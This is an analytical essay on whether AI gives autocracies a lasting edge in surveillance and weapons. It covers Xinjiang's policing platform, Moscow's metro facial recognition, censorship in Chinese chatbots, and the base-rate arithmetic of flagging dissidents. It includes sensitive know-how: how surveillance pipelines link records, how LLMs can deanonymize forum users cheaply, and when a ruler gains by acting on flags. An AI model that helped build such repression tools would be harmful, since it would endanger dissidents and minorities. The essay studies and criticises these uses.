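# Whether AI gives authoritarian states a decisive advantage in surveillance and weapons, and whether democracies must keep pace

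## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as recognising a face, reading a message or steering a drone. Governments use it to watch people and to fight wars. Many politicians, researchers and heads of AI companies argue that authoritarian governments will gain most from both uses, perhaps so much that neither their own people nor foreign armies could resist them. They conclude that democracies must stay ahead in the technology. In an authoritarian state, or autocracy, the people cannot remove their rulers in free elections, and independent courts cannot check those rulers. A decisive advantage is one large enough to settle the outcome.

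Written out as premises, the last of which is also the conclusion, the argument runs:

1. AI makes surveillance and repression cheaper and more complete.
2. AI strengthens armies.
3. Authoritarian states gain more from both than democracies do.
4. The gain could become permanent.
5. Democracies must therefore stay ahead in AI.

The case for premise 1 is largely about labour. *The Digital Dictators* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, starts with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. By 1989 it had almost 100,000 employees and between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million people. Few dictatorships could match that. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had one security agent or informant for every 5,090 citizens, and Chad under Hissène Habré had one for every 10,000. A regime doesn't have to pay wages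 to software that reads messages and tracks movements, so even a poor one could buy surveillance on a scale it could never have staffed.

Premise 2 alone gives neither side an advantage, since any army can buy software. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which its defenders usually base on what restrains rulers. In *AI Favors Autocracy, But Democracies Can Still Fight Back*, Qi reasons that autocrats mainly want to keep power, while voters and political opponents restrain democratic leaders from the most destructive uses. But Qi adds that AI favours autocracies only if democracies neglect to respond. That condition makes premise 3 a prediction about how democracies will behave, which could turn out false even if the technology works as well as its sellers promise.

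Premise 4 is the most speculative. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* argues nearly the opposite: a regime that relies on digital control also takes on new risks, and the system that protects the regime becomes its weak point.

Premise 5 follows from the other four only with a further assumption, seldom stated, that being ahead would prevent the harm. This is at least plausible for weapons but much less so for surveillance. An interior ministry can run its cameras on software several years behind the best, and a better American model doesn't stop them from working. A democratic lead would help the people being watched only in some other way, for instance if it let democracies withhold a component the ministry needs.

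### Three meanings of "decisive"

People who call the advantage decisive may mean that no protest, strike or coup can bring down a regime that has it. They may mean that it gives a state an army its rivals cannot resist. Or they may mean that the leading state can use its AI to build better AI, widening its lead until nobody else can catch up.

In practice, a state can have one of these without the other. North Korea has one security agent or informant for every 40 citizens, according to Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, and one family has ruled it since 1948, yet its conventional army is much weaker than the American and South Korean forces across the border. The Soviet Union had one of the two most powerful militaries in the world when it broke up in 1991. East Germany doesn't fit well even with the narrow claim about regime safety, since the Stasi had its enormous staff in 1989, the year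 the Berlin Wall fell.

Evidence for one meaning is therefore not evidence for the others. If protests become rarer in cities that buy camera software, that is evidence about whether regimes are safe at home, not about who would win a war. If a drone with onboard AI hits more of its targets, that matters to armies but very little to a government facing a crowd in its own capital. If American models score higher than Chinese ones on a test, that shows a lead on the test. The lead affects policing or combat only once somebody uses the models there, and it reinforces itself only if better models speed up the development of the next ones.

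### How the idea arose

For about two decades, the common view in the West was that information technology would ruin dictatorships. In June 1989, shortly after the killing of protesters in Beijing, former US president Ronald Reagan predicted in a speech that the "Goliath of totalitarianism" would fall to the "David of the microchip" (Los Angeles Times, *Tide of Democracy Sweeping Over China, East Europe, Reagan Says*). Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, used the same idea to argue for trade with China, which then had about nine million internet addresses. He said liberty would spread "by cell phone and cable modem" and compared China's attempt to control the internet to trying to nail Jell-O to the wall.

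Ten years later China had more than 380 million internet users and, according to Diamond (2010), *Liberation Technology*, some 50,000 internet police. Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford, used the term for any information technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom. He was hopeful. His leading example was Sun Zhigang, a young migrant who died in 2003 after a beating in a Chinese detention centre. A newspaper exposed the killing, outrage spread online, and within months the government announced that it would close more than 800 such centres. But local officials then jailed the newspaper's editor, and the authorities shut down the website of the lawyer who defended him. Diamond recalled that Victorian enthusiasts had expected the telegraph to bring peace, and he concluded that political organisation and strategy, along with deeper social and economic forces,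 would decide who won the contest over these tools.

One of Diamond's reasons for hope was that the Chinese produced too much communication for the state to monitor and censor it all. That limit exists because the work takes human labour, so machine reading might remove it.

The reversal came between 2018 and 2020, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari stated it most boldly. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018) describes democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. Dictatorships gather information and power in one place, which was inefficient with twentieth-century technology because nobody could process everything fast enough to decide well. Harari counts this among the reasons the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. But machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples, works better with more data, so a state that ignores privacy and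 pools the records of a billion people will get better algorithms than one that holds partial records on a million. Harari concluded that the old handicap of authoritarian regimes "may become their decisive advantage".

Harari uses "decisive" to describe the relative efficiency of whole societies. This is closest to the idea of a self-feeding lead, though he does not show that the advantage would compound. He supports his claim mostly with thought experiments, such as a North Korea where everyone wears a bracelet that detects anger at the leader's portrait. The one working system he describes at any length is Israel's surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank, where phone taps, cameras, drones and software let a small number of soldiers control about 2.5 million people. This is good evidence for premise 1 but poor evidence for premise 3, because the state running the system holds competitive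 elections, even if the Palestinians it watches there cannot vote in them.

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues looked at 91 dictatorships that had survived their first year. Of these, 37 fell between 2000 and 2017, and those still standing had used significantly more digital repression on average. From 1946 to 2000, the typical dictatorship had ruled for around ten years; after 2000, it had ruled for nearly 25. They also found that regimes that step up digital repression tend to torture and kill more opponents, so regimes seem to use the software to guide the older methods rather than replace them.

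These numbers concern only regime safety, and they support a claim about AI less strongly than they appear to. The essay counts blocking websites and shutting down the internet as digital repression, and neither requires AI. A regime that had lasted 25 years by 2020 took power around 1995, before any of the tools in question existed. A government strong enough to survive may also be able to afford the equipment. The essay also includes contrary evidence, since protests accounted for 23 percent of the authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, up from about 16 percent in the earlier period.

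The argument became official American advice in 2021. On 1 March, Inside Defense reported, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence approved its final report, which treated most of its subject as a matter of competition with China. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they called China's domestic use of AI a "chilling precedent", warned that rival militaries were adopting AI to erode America's technological advantage, and wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They asked for $40 billion in federal research money as a "modest down payment". The letter includes premises 1, 2 and 5, but it doesn't support premise 3 because it never compares how much autocracies and democracies stand to gain. From 2024 to 2026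 the heads of AI companies took up the argument, most prominently Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose essays urge democracies to hold the lead in the most powerful systems.

### Which states count as authoritarian

Premise 3 compares two groups of countries that have no sharp boundary between them. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-step scale. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its chief executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but with too little freedom of speech and association, or too little fairness, for them to count as free and fair. An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections. A liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

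For 2025 they class China as a closed autocracy; Russia, Iran, India and Ukraine as electoral autocracies; and Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States as electoral democracies. Israel stopped being classed as a liberal democracy in 2023. The United States lost that status in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, after its score on a 0-to-1 index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year.

In a commentary for the same report, four principal investigators of the project that supplies the data call the cut-off points between the labels arbitrary and warn that countries in one category can be quite dissimilar. Ukraine and Russia are an example. *Ukraine*, a country profile by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy, rates the country mid-range on representation, rights and participation, low on the rule of law, and in the top quarter of the world for civil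 society. Ukrainians voted a sitting president out of office in 2019. Gradual decline is also hard to classify. El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio (2026), writing for the Human Rights Foundation, observe that elected leaders now tend to weaken institutions little by little, and that indexes cannot easily identify the moment when a democracy has broken down.

This matters because many users of the technology are not autocracies. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) cites a 2019 index that found AI surveillance in 56 of 176 countries. Ukraine and Israel have used AI in war. The United States, a leading developer of both the models and the weapons, is a democracy in decline by the Gothenburg measure. If a democracy builds a tool this year, a different kind of government may control it in ten years.

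### Basic terms

Much of the recent debate concerns large language models, the AI systems the public knows as chatbots. They are trained on huge amounts of text and can read, summarise, classify and write language. Censors and intelligence officers would use them mainly for reading, since a model can sort a million messages by subject or tone. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning chips and processing power. Only a few companies can make the best chips, so governments use export controls, which are laws that restrict the sale of chips, chip-making machines or computing services to certain countries.

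Two practices let AI capabilities spread despite such controls. One is the release of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. The other is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. A rival can do this without access to the stronger model's parameters.

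In this debate, a lead is the time by which one side's AI capabilities are ahead of the other's. If the lead is six months, the follower will be able to do six months from now what the leader can do today. Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster and take more risk because the other might get there first. This pressure can arise even if neither side is reckless, as long as each believes the other is close.

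The main distinction between military uses of AI is whether a person makes the final decision. A decision-support system proposes targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person, although someone who approves a long list of proposals in a hurry may exercise little judgment. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Facial recognition software converts an image of a face into numbers and compares them with those of stored faces. Lighting, angle and age change how a face looks, so no match is exact, and the operator has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A looser setting produces more false positives (people or objects wrongly flagged as a threat or target) but fewer false negatives (real threats or targets that the system misses). The proportion of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate, which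 is the share of a population that has the trait the system is looking for. If almost nobody in a population is planning an attack, most of the people flagged will be innocent, even if the system is good.

Harari describes a false positive from October 2017, when a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's translation software rendered the words as "hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him when they discovered the error. His detention required enforcers, meaning the police, soldiers and officials who carry out a government's orders by force, as well as the software's mistake.

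## How AI surveillance works, from data collection to arrest

Before a camera image or phone record can lead to an arrest, the state has to collect traces of what people do, work out whose they are, combine them into one file per person, pick out the suspicious files and send officers to find the person. The labour-saving argument for premise 1 therefore depends on the slowest of these steps. A regime whose software reads a billion messages still needs officers if they must follow up every alert in person.

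Much of what outsiders know about China's systems comes from procurement notices, police announcements and state media. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that draws heavily on such documents, warns that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate what their systems can do. A tender is evidence that an office wanted a capability, and an advertisement is evidence that a company hoped to sell one, but neither is evidence that the system works.

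### Collecting the traces

China publishes no full count of its cameras. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) puts the number at 700 million, or one for every two citizens. Ryan and colleagues cite an estimate of 600 million for Skynet, one of several national programmes. Not every camera is linked to face-matching software. In Moscow, about a third of the city's 230,000 cameras were linked to it in 2024, according to Russian ministry figures cited in *Surveillance of the population*, a briefing by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

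Other systems collect data that cameras miss. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes "data doors" at some checkpoints in Xinjiang, the north-western region where China has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. These doors read the hardware identifiers of passing phones without the owners' knowledge. According to the same report, drivers in the region have had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol since 2016. Moscow's metro has let passengers pay with their faces since 2021, which links a photograph to a bank card. Russian law also requires internet providers to install equipment that lets the security services monitor traffic as it passes.

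Surveillance also extends to private messages, since software must scan a message to block it by its content. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment by a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, recounts that when a man joked about the conversation to a colleague on WeChat, China's main messaging app, the message vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague.

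All of this equipment is in use, and it needs little labour once installed. People still have to collect information that no sensor can detect, such as how religious a family is.

### From a face to a match

Facial recognition software first finds the face in an image. A neural network then converts it into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on many photographs of the same people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction and pictures of two different people don't. No single number stands for the width of a nose or the colour of an eye. A common measure of the similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

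s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the directions are the same and close to 0 when the faces have nothing in common. The software reports a match when s is at least T, the threshold the operator has set.

Checking a traveller against a passport takes one comparison, while finding a stranger in a database takes as many as there are stored faces. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two ways of running such a search. In "investigation" mode, the similarity threshold is zero, so the software always returns a list of the closest faces and a person has to judge whether any of them is right. In "identification" mode, the threshold is higher and the software returns only the candidates that clear it, which may be none. A detective with a single photograph can use investigation mode, but a metro system with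 millions of passengers needs identification mode because nobody could check a list of candidates for each passenger.

The best face recognition software rarely misses a match when the images are good. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave a miss rate of 0.15 percent for algorithms from Japan's NEC in one-to-many searches, at a fixed rate of false positives. In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised a top result in the latest round of NIST's tests. Mid-ranked products also perform well. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (March 2026) described a newcomer that ranked slightly above the middle of more than 350 algorithms in the one-to-one test. In its best category, it failed to match 1.08 percent of genuine pairs at a threshold that let through one false match in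 a million.

The risk of a false match grows with the size of the database. If f is the chance that two different people match, and the comparisons are independent, a search against N stored faces produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f at one in a million, that is about 1 percent for a list of 10,000 people and about 63 percent for a list of a million. Operators of large databases therefore have to raise the match threshold and accept more misses. This problem is in addition to the base-rate problem.

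Street cameras also take worse pictures than border booths do, and people misuse the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The software had produced a bad match, but any officer who compared her with the surveillance footage could have caught it, because the suspect was not pregnant.

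### One file per person

A match gives the police a name. To link that name to the person's movements, purchases and relatives, they need an identifier that the records share, which in China is the national identity card number. People have to show the card for so many services that records from different offices can be linked by its number.

Cities do much of the work of combining data, using what Chinese officials call a "city brain". Pudong, a district of Shanghai, has had one in operation since 2018. It tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish violations. According to press reports collected by Ryan and colleagues, it is connected to at least 290,000 cameras and shares over 8,000 video channels with the police. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town within Pudong, issued a tender for a platform that would spot illegally parked cars and also "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and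 trigger alarms". Baidu, the search engine company, won the contract. The tender did not define which gatherings merited an alarm, and it is unclear what the finished system does in practice.

In one official success story, a police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had matched a man in the street to a wanted fugitive and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes.

Linking these systems has been slow, though. Weber notes that cities and provinces bought from different firms, and that police software often doesn't work with other departments' software in the same city. Two groups of provinces and cities, with about 283 million people in total, have begun sharing data. Weber concludes that the Communist Party can monitor a fifth of the population on a pair of screens. This is probably an overstatement, since linking databases falls far short of watching everyone in them.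 By Weber's own account, information from Tibet still passes up through layers of officials.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The system in Xinjiang that goes by this name covers every step, and outsiders have examined part of it directly. Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that police and other officials use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. The researchers could reconstruct what officials entered and what alerts they received, but they had no password and never connected to the servers, so the workings of the central system remained largely unknown.

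Officials filled in the app's forms on home visits, in the street and inside the "political education" camps. They recorded a person's height to the centimetre, blood type, car colour, political affiliation, bank account and relatives. They also recorded whether the person used any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which get round China's website blocks. In some settings they had to say whether the person belonged to one of 36 problem categories.

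Alerts could result from ordinary behaviour, such as using more electricity than normal, driving a car registered to someone else, letting a phone go "off-grid", staying abroad too long, or being related to someone who had just acquired a new phone number. The authorities also treated avoiding the front door and seldom socialising with neighbours as suspicious. Donating to a mosque counted too, but most of the triggers did not mention religion or ethnicity.

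When the system raised an alert, an official had to follow it up. If the alert concerned electricity use, the official received the meter readings, went to ask about them, and chose a reason from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no household use, or no explanation. The official then recorded whether the police should investigate further. For people the system flagged at checkpoints, the code listed three responses: collecting information, holding the person for interrogation, or arresting them immediately.

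Former residents described living under this surveillance. One woman's mother told an official on the phone that she had had her number for 11 years. He insisted it was seven, and she was so frightened that she hung up. She then used her son's identity card to buy a new SIM card and called her daughter with it, and the authorities detained both mother and son. Police released one man from a detention centre as innocent, and he moved around freely for a week until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Officers told him the list changed daily and advised him to stay at home.

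Little of this needed advanced AI. Cameras recognised faces and number plates, but much of the flagging seemed to run on simple conditional rules, such as "if the driver isn't the registered owner, investigate". Human Rights Watch thought the platform might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised. The system did, however, need many people. From 2014 the regional government sent 200,000 cadres from state offices and companies to visit and watch families in a region with 13 million Turkic Muslims. That was twice as many people as the Stasi employed in 1989. One official complained that colleagues' eyes were "tired and reddened" from keeping up. The app scored officials on their performance, and the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal.

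According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions of the software also wrongly classed some people as high-risk, and police had orders to follow the platform without question. No court reviewed the alerts before people were sent to the camps. Credible estimates are that the camps held up to one million people, so a crude system was enough for mass detention once the state supplied the staff and removed the legal obstacles. Xinjiang therefore supports premise 1's claim about completeness much better than its claim about cost.

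### Moscow's camera network

Moscow's system, Sfera, is narrower and needs much less labour. It compares faces in the metro with a list of wanted people and alerts police already on duty in the stations, so nobody has to visit 13 million people at home.

Russia's political use of facial recognition began with searches of camera footage after protests. Reuters' *Facial recognition helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* drew on more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had played an important role in the arrest of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. Some case files mention police comparing passport photographs with city footage. *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters*, by OVD-Info, a Russian group that gives detainees legal aid, documents how the authorities often hide the use of facial recognition in such cases.

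After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian police began stopping people before they could protest. *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, by the Reuters reporter Lena Masri, describes the case of Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee who had stood alone in Pushkin Square with a home-made anti-war poster. Just over a week later, officers stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest and told him the system had flagged him for his activism. They released him without charge after a few hours, but police detained him again the same day. OVD-Info counted 141 such preventive detentions in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022) reported that the system helped police detain 43 people in the metro on a single public holiday that June.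 These figures include only the cases that a monitoring group heard about, so the true numbers are probably higher, but they are far smaller than Xinjiang's.

The journalist Pyotr Ivanov was among those stopped that day. The International Press Institute's *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists* reports that he had no criminal record and had not recently been to a protest, and that the officers holding him didn't know why the system had flagged him. He ended up in a police station because somebody had decided to add his face to the list. The camera had identified him correctly, so a more accurate algorithm would have flagged him too.

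Such a list can easily be put to new uses. In October 2025 police detained a 19-year-old in the metro while he was contesting his conscription, and he found around 20 other young men in the same position at the draft centre, according to a rights group cited in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025). The group told The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, that when a man appeals, the enlistment office passes his details to the city as those of an alleged draft dodger, and facial recognition cameras are then used to find him.

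Courts have done little to limit Moscow's use of facial recognition. By the end of 2022, detainees had filed 18 lawsuits against the metro system with help from OVD-Info. By Reuters' count, courts upheld about 90 percent of 153 appealed guilty verdicts in cases involving surveillance evidence. In July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Moscow's use of facial recognition against a solo protester had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. In March 2024, police detained several people who had attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, reportedly after identifying them from camera footage or online video.

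Claims about the rest of Russia are harder to judge. The head of NtechLab, a Russian facial recognition company, said in October 2023 that its system was working in 60 regions, up from five in 2021, but this is a sales claim. Leaked documents described by the investigative outlet VSquare show at least 11.2 billion roubles (over €111 million) budgeted for development from 2024 to 2026. A human rights lawyer told the EU agency that poorer regions still have far less equipment.

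### What language models have added since 2023

Computer vision was already mature when chatbots arrived. Language models instead made a difference in censorship, where older filters relied mainly on lists of banned words, and in the paperwork of bureaucracies that depend on reports.

AI tools are most clearly in use in censorship. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of the work, scanning posts, flagging violations and deleting banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, which all have to censor their own platforms, sell the tools to smaller companies. But those companies still hire human reviewers. In a sample of 100 job advertisements for these roles from 2025, employers asked for "political acumen" and usually offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Reviewers handle satire, coded language and posts in Uyghur or Tibetan, and their corrections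 help train the software. Commercial models handle minority languages badly. State-funded researchers at Minzu University in Beijing are trying to build models that can monitor opinion in those languages, but the work is still mostly at the research stage.

Law gives a reason the human reviewers may stay. People who fear punishment censor themselves or speak in code, so the state collects fewer examples of open dissent that could train a model to recognise it. Scholars call this the "authoritarian data problem". It slows the software most when a protest is new, as with the blank sheets of paper that demonstrators held up in 2022, and less once a human censor has seen the symbol and labelled it.

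Ryan and colleagues also tested how Chinese models handle images. They assembled about 200 pictures, of which 160 related to 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the Falun Gong religious movement, and the rest were controls. They asked four Chinese models and two American ones to describe each picture and explain its significance in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen, running on the company's own international service, answered fewer than 30 percent of the sensitive prompts. On an American host, the same model answered 98 percent in English, 80 percent in simplified Chinese and 65 percent in traditional Chinese.

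The gap between the two hosts points to a filter around the model. The refusals that remained on the American host, nearly all of them explicit, suggest that the developers also trained some censorship into the model. Under a 2025 Chinese national standard, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of questions on forbidden topics and fewer than 5 percent of others. The filter was imprecise, since Qwen on Alibaba's service also refused 15 percent of a control set made up mostly of foreign protests, such as Black Lives Matter marches. The experiment measured what a chatbot tells its users, so it is only indirect evidence about policing. Still, a filter that can pick out a protest in a user's upload could do the same with pictures on a social network.

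The evidence is thinner for police work. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its city brain had integrated a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. One in Gansu province said its platform could "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics". Weber writes that such models can let officers search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie. Weber also describes a hypothetical scenario, based on a product that Lenovo launched in March 2025, in which software agents cancel a dissident's train tickets and assign re-education sessions after a protest. Two cities have signed up for the product, and people there still set the goals and approve the important decisions. Ryan and colleagues say generative AI in the city brains is at a relatively early stage, which fits the published evidence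 better.

AI companies can see some of the demand for surveillance tools in their users' requests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, possibly in China, who asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan X, Facebook and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. Another user wanted a proposal for a model that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people with Uyghur connections. OpenAI banned both accounts but could not establish whether either tool was used. Its *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes bans that year on more accounts, probably Chinese, that had sought help designing monitoring systems. The company sells American AI and presents these bans as part of building "democratic AI", so it has an interest in publicising them, though it calls its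 evidence a limited snapshot.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who mainly had ChatGPT polish status reports on "cyber special operations", which were campaigns to harass and discredit critics at home and abroad. According to the user, 300 operators worked on these campaigns in one province, and teams there had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. OpenAI matched some of the described campaigns to real posts online, but it couldn't confirm the staffing or the use of those models. If the staffing figure is right, the operation still needed a lot of labour even with language models available. It also had little need of an American company, since it could run open-weight models on its own computers without risking a ban.

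### Courts and prisons

In China, authorities can keep using data about a suspect after the arrest. Shanghai's 206 System, built by the voice-recognition company iFlyTek and launched in 2019, combines evidence from police, prosecutors and courts. It can also rate how dangerous a suspect is, to inform decisions on arrest and suspended sentences. Two academics with inside access found that it used more than 50 variables for pre-trial decisions, including occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation without fully disclosing the data or accuracy figures behind it.

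In 2023 Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents, and they added DeepSeek in March 2025. The system recommends sentences and monitors departures from its advice. Prosecutors still formally make the decisions, but one who wants to drop a case the system recommends prosecuting, or to ask for probation where it suggests prison, has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, a conviction rate of 99.7 percent, so software could hardly produce many more guilty verdicts. It could make cases faster, and Anhui province reports that a similar system cuts prosecutors' review time by 50 to 70 percent. A system in Shenzhen drafts judgments for judges to confirm, but so far only in civil and commercial cases.

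Chinese state media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial recognition roll-call that also flagged inmates who supposedly looked angry, so that a psychologist could step in. The prison administration of Fujian province said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments into profiles that would predict their behaviour. These are the institutions' own descriptions, with no published measure of accuracy. Prisoners have no outside body to appeal to if the software gets them wrong.

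## Why predicting dissent produces false alarms

Moscow's metro system matches passengers' faces against a list of people officials have already chosen. A government that wants to stop opposition before it starts has a harder task, because it must pick out future organisers from millions of people who have done nothing yet. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that no software will ever do this well. As in face matching, somebody has to set a threshold for flagging people. A strict threshold misses more opponents, while a loose one flags more harmless people, who may turn against the state if it punishes them. The paper calls this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argues that neither more data nor better engineering can remove it.

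They accept that AI can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects. If they are right, premise 1 holds for tracking known people but not for finding unknown ones.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Their example is a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with 99 percent accuracy. Suppose this means it flags 99 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. On average, it will flag 9.9 of the ten threats and about 10,000 of the other 999,990 people.

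Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged person really is a threat. With P(A | B) standing for the probability of A if B is true, it runs:

P(threat | flag) = P(flag | threat) P(threat) / [P(flag | threat) P(threat) + P(flag | harmless) P(harmless)]

= (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999)

≈ 0.001

So about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. Accuracy is a misleading measure when threats are this rare, because software that flagged nobody would be correct for 99.999 percent of the population. The flags still narrow the search from a million people to 10,000, each about 100 times as likely as the average person to be a threat.

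How a government can use 10,000 flags depends on its staff. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that if analysts verify every flag, a backlog builds up and the state loses the speed that made the software attractive. Letting the software act without review avoids that delay, but then every mistake has consequences for somebody.

### How much better software would help

Bayes' rule is fixed, but better software can lower one of its inputs, the false-positive rate. This qualifies Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." If the rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 and the software still caught 99 percent of threats, the same search would wrongly flag about 10 people instead of 10,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of innocent people flagged for each real threat is the false-positive rate divided by the base rate. False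 alarms therefore stop far outnumbering real threats when the false-positive rate falls to about the base rate.

A second test has a similar effect. If it is also 99 percent accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will clear all but about 100 of the 10,000 innocent people.

| Search of a million people, ten of them threats | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per threat |
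|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 1% false positives | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1,010 |
| Two independent checks, 1% each | 9.8 | 100 | 10 |
| Three independent checks, 1% each | 9.7 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One check, 1 in 100,000 false positives | 9.9 | 10 | 1 |

Independent checks are hard to get because two programs that read the same messages will probably misread the same sarcastic joke. A check that draws on different evidence, such as bank records or an interview, should be less likely to repeat the mistake.

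There is some evidence that language models can do this second-stage work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the identifying details from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and tried to match them to LinkedIn profiles. Their software first shortlisted candidates by comparing summaries of each person, and a language model then reasoned about which candidate, if any, was the match. They set the system so that 99 percent of the matches it reported were correct. The first stage alone then found 4.4 percent of the true matches, and the two stages together found 45.1 percent. An older method without language models found 0.1 percent.

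In a separate experiment, an AI agent with web access identified people from their profiles for $1 to $4 each. At those prices, checking 10,000 flagged people again would cost at most $40,000.

The matching test was easier than a search for dissidents in two ways. Every account had a true match among the candidates, and Lermen and colleagues note that most guesses will be wrong when a match is very unlikely to exist. Investigators can also check a person's identity against facts such as an employer or a university, but they have much less evidence for checking whether someone intends to organise a strike next year.

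Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore right that a trade-off remains unless predictions are perfect. They also say that better AI can only shift the trade-off, but cutting false alarms from 10,000 to 10 might be all that a secret police force needs.

### When a ruler gains by flagging someone

Whether 1,010 innocent people per threat is too many depends on what each kind of mistake costs the ruler. Let p be the probability that a person is a threat, C_false the cost of acting against someone harmless, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real threat alone. Suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Acting against the person then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The ruler does better to act when

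(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the threshold for any two-way decision from expected costs. In one of its examples, it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment even if the payment is most likely legitimate.

If missing a threat and raising a false alarm harm the ruler equally, he should act only on people who are more likely than not to be threats. If a miss does him 99 times as much harm, the threshold drops to 1 percent. In the million-person search, he would gain by acting on all 10,000 flags if a miss harmed him more than 1,010 times as much as a false alarm. That ratio is high but not absurd for a ruler who fears that a single organiser could bring him down and who faces almost no consequences for jailing the wrong person. A government that has to answer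 to courts, newspapers and voters suffers more from each false alarm, so it can act on fewer of the same flags. This gives premise 3 some support, but only in the sense that an autocrat can use the software to repress more people, which may or may not make him safer.

Stalin once came close to stating his own threshold. According to the biography *Stalin*, he told a meeting on 2 June 1937 that citizens had a duty to report any failings they noticed: "Even if only 5 percent are true, it will still be worthwhile." If he meant that the state should act on such reports, that threshold would suit a ruler who loses 19 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm.

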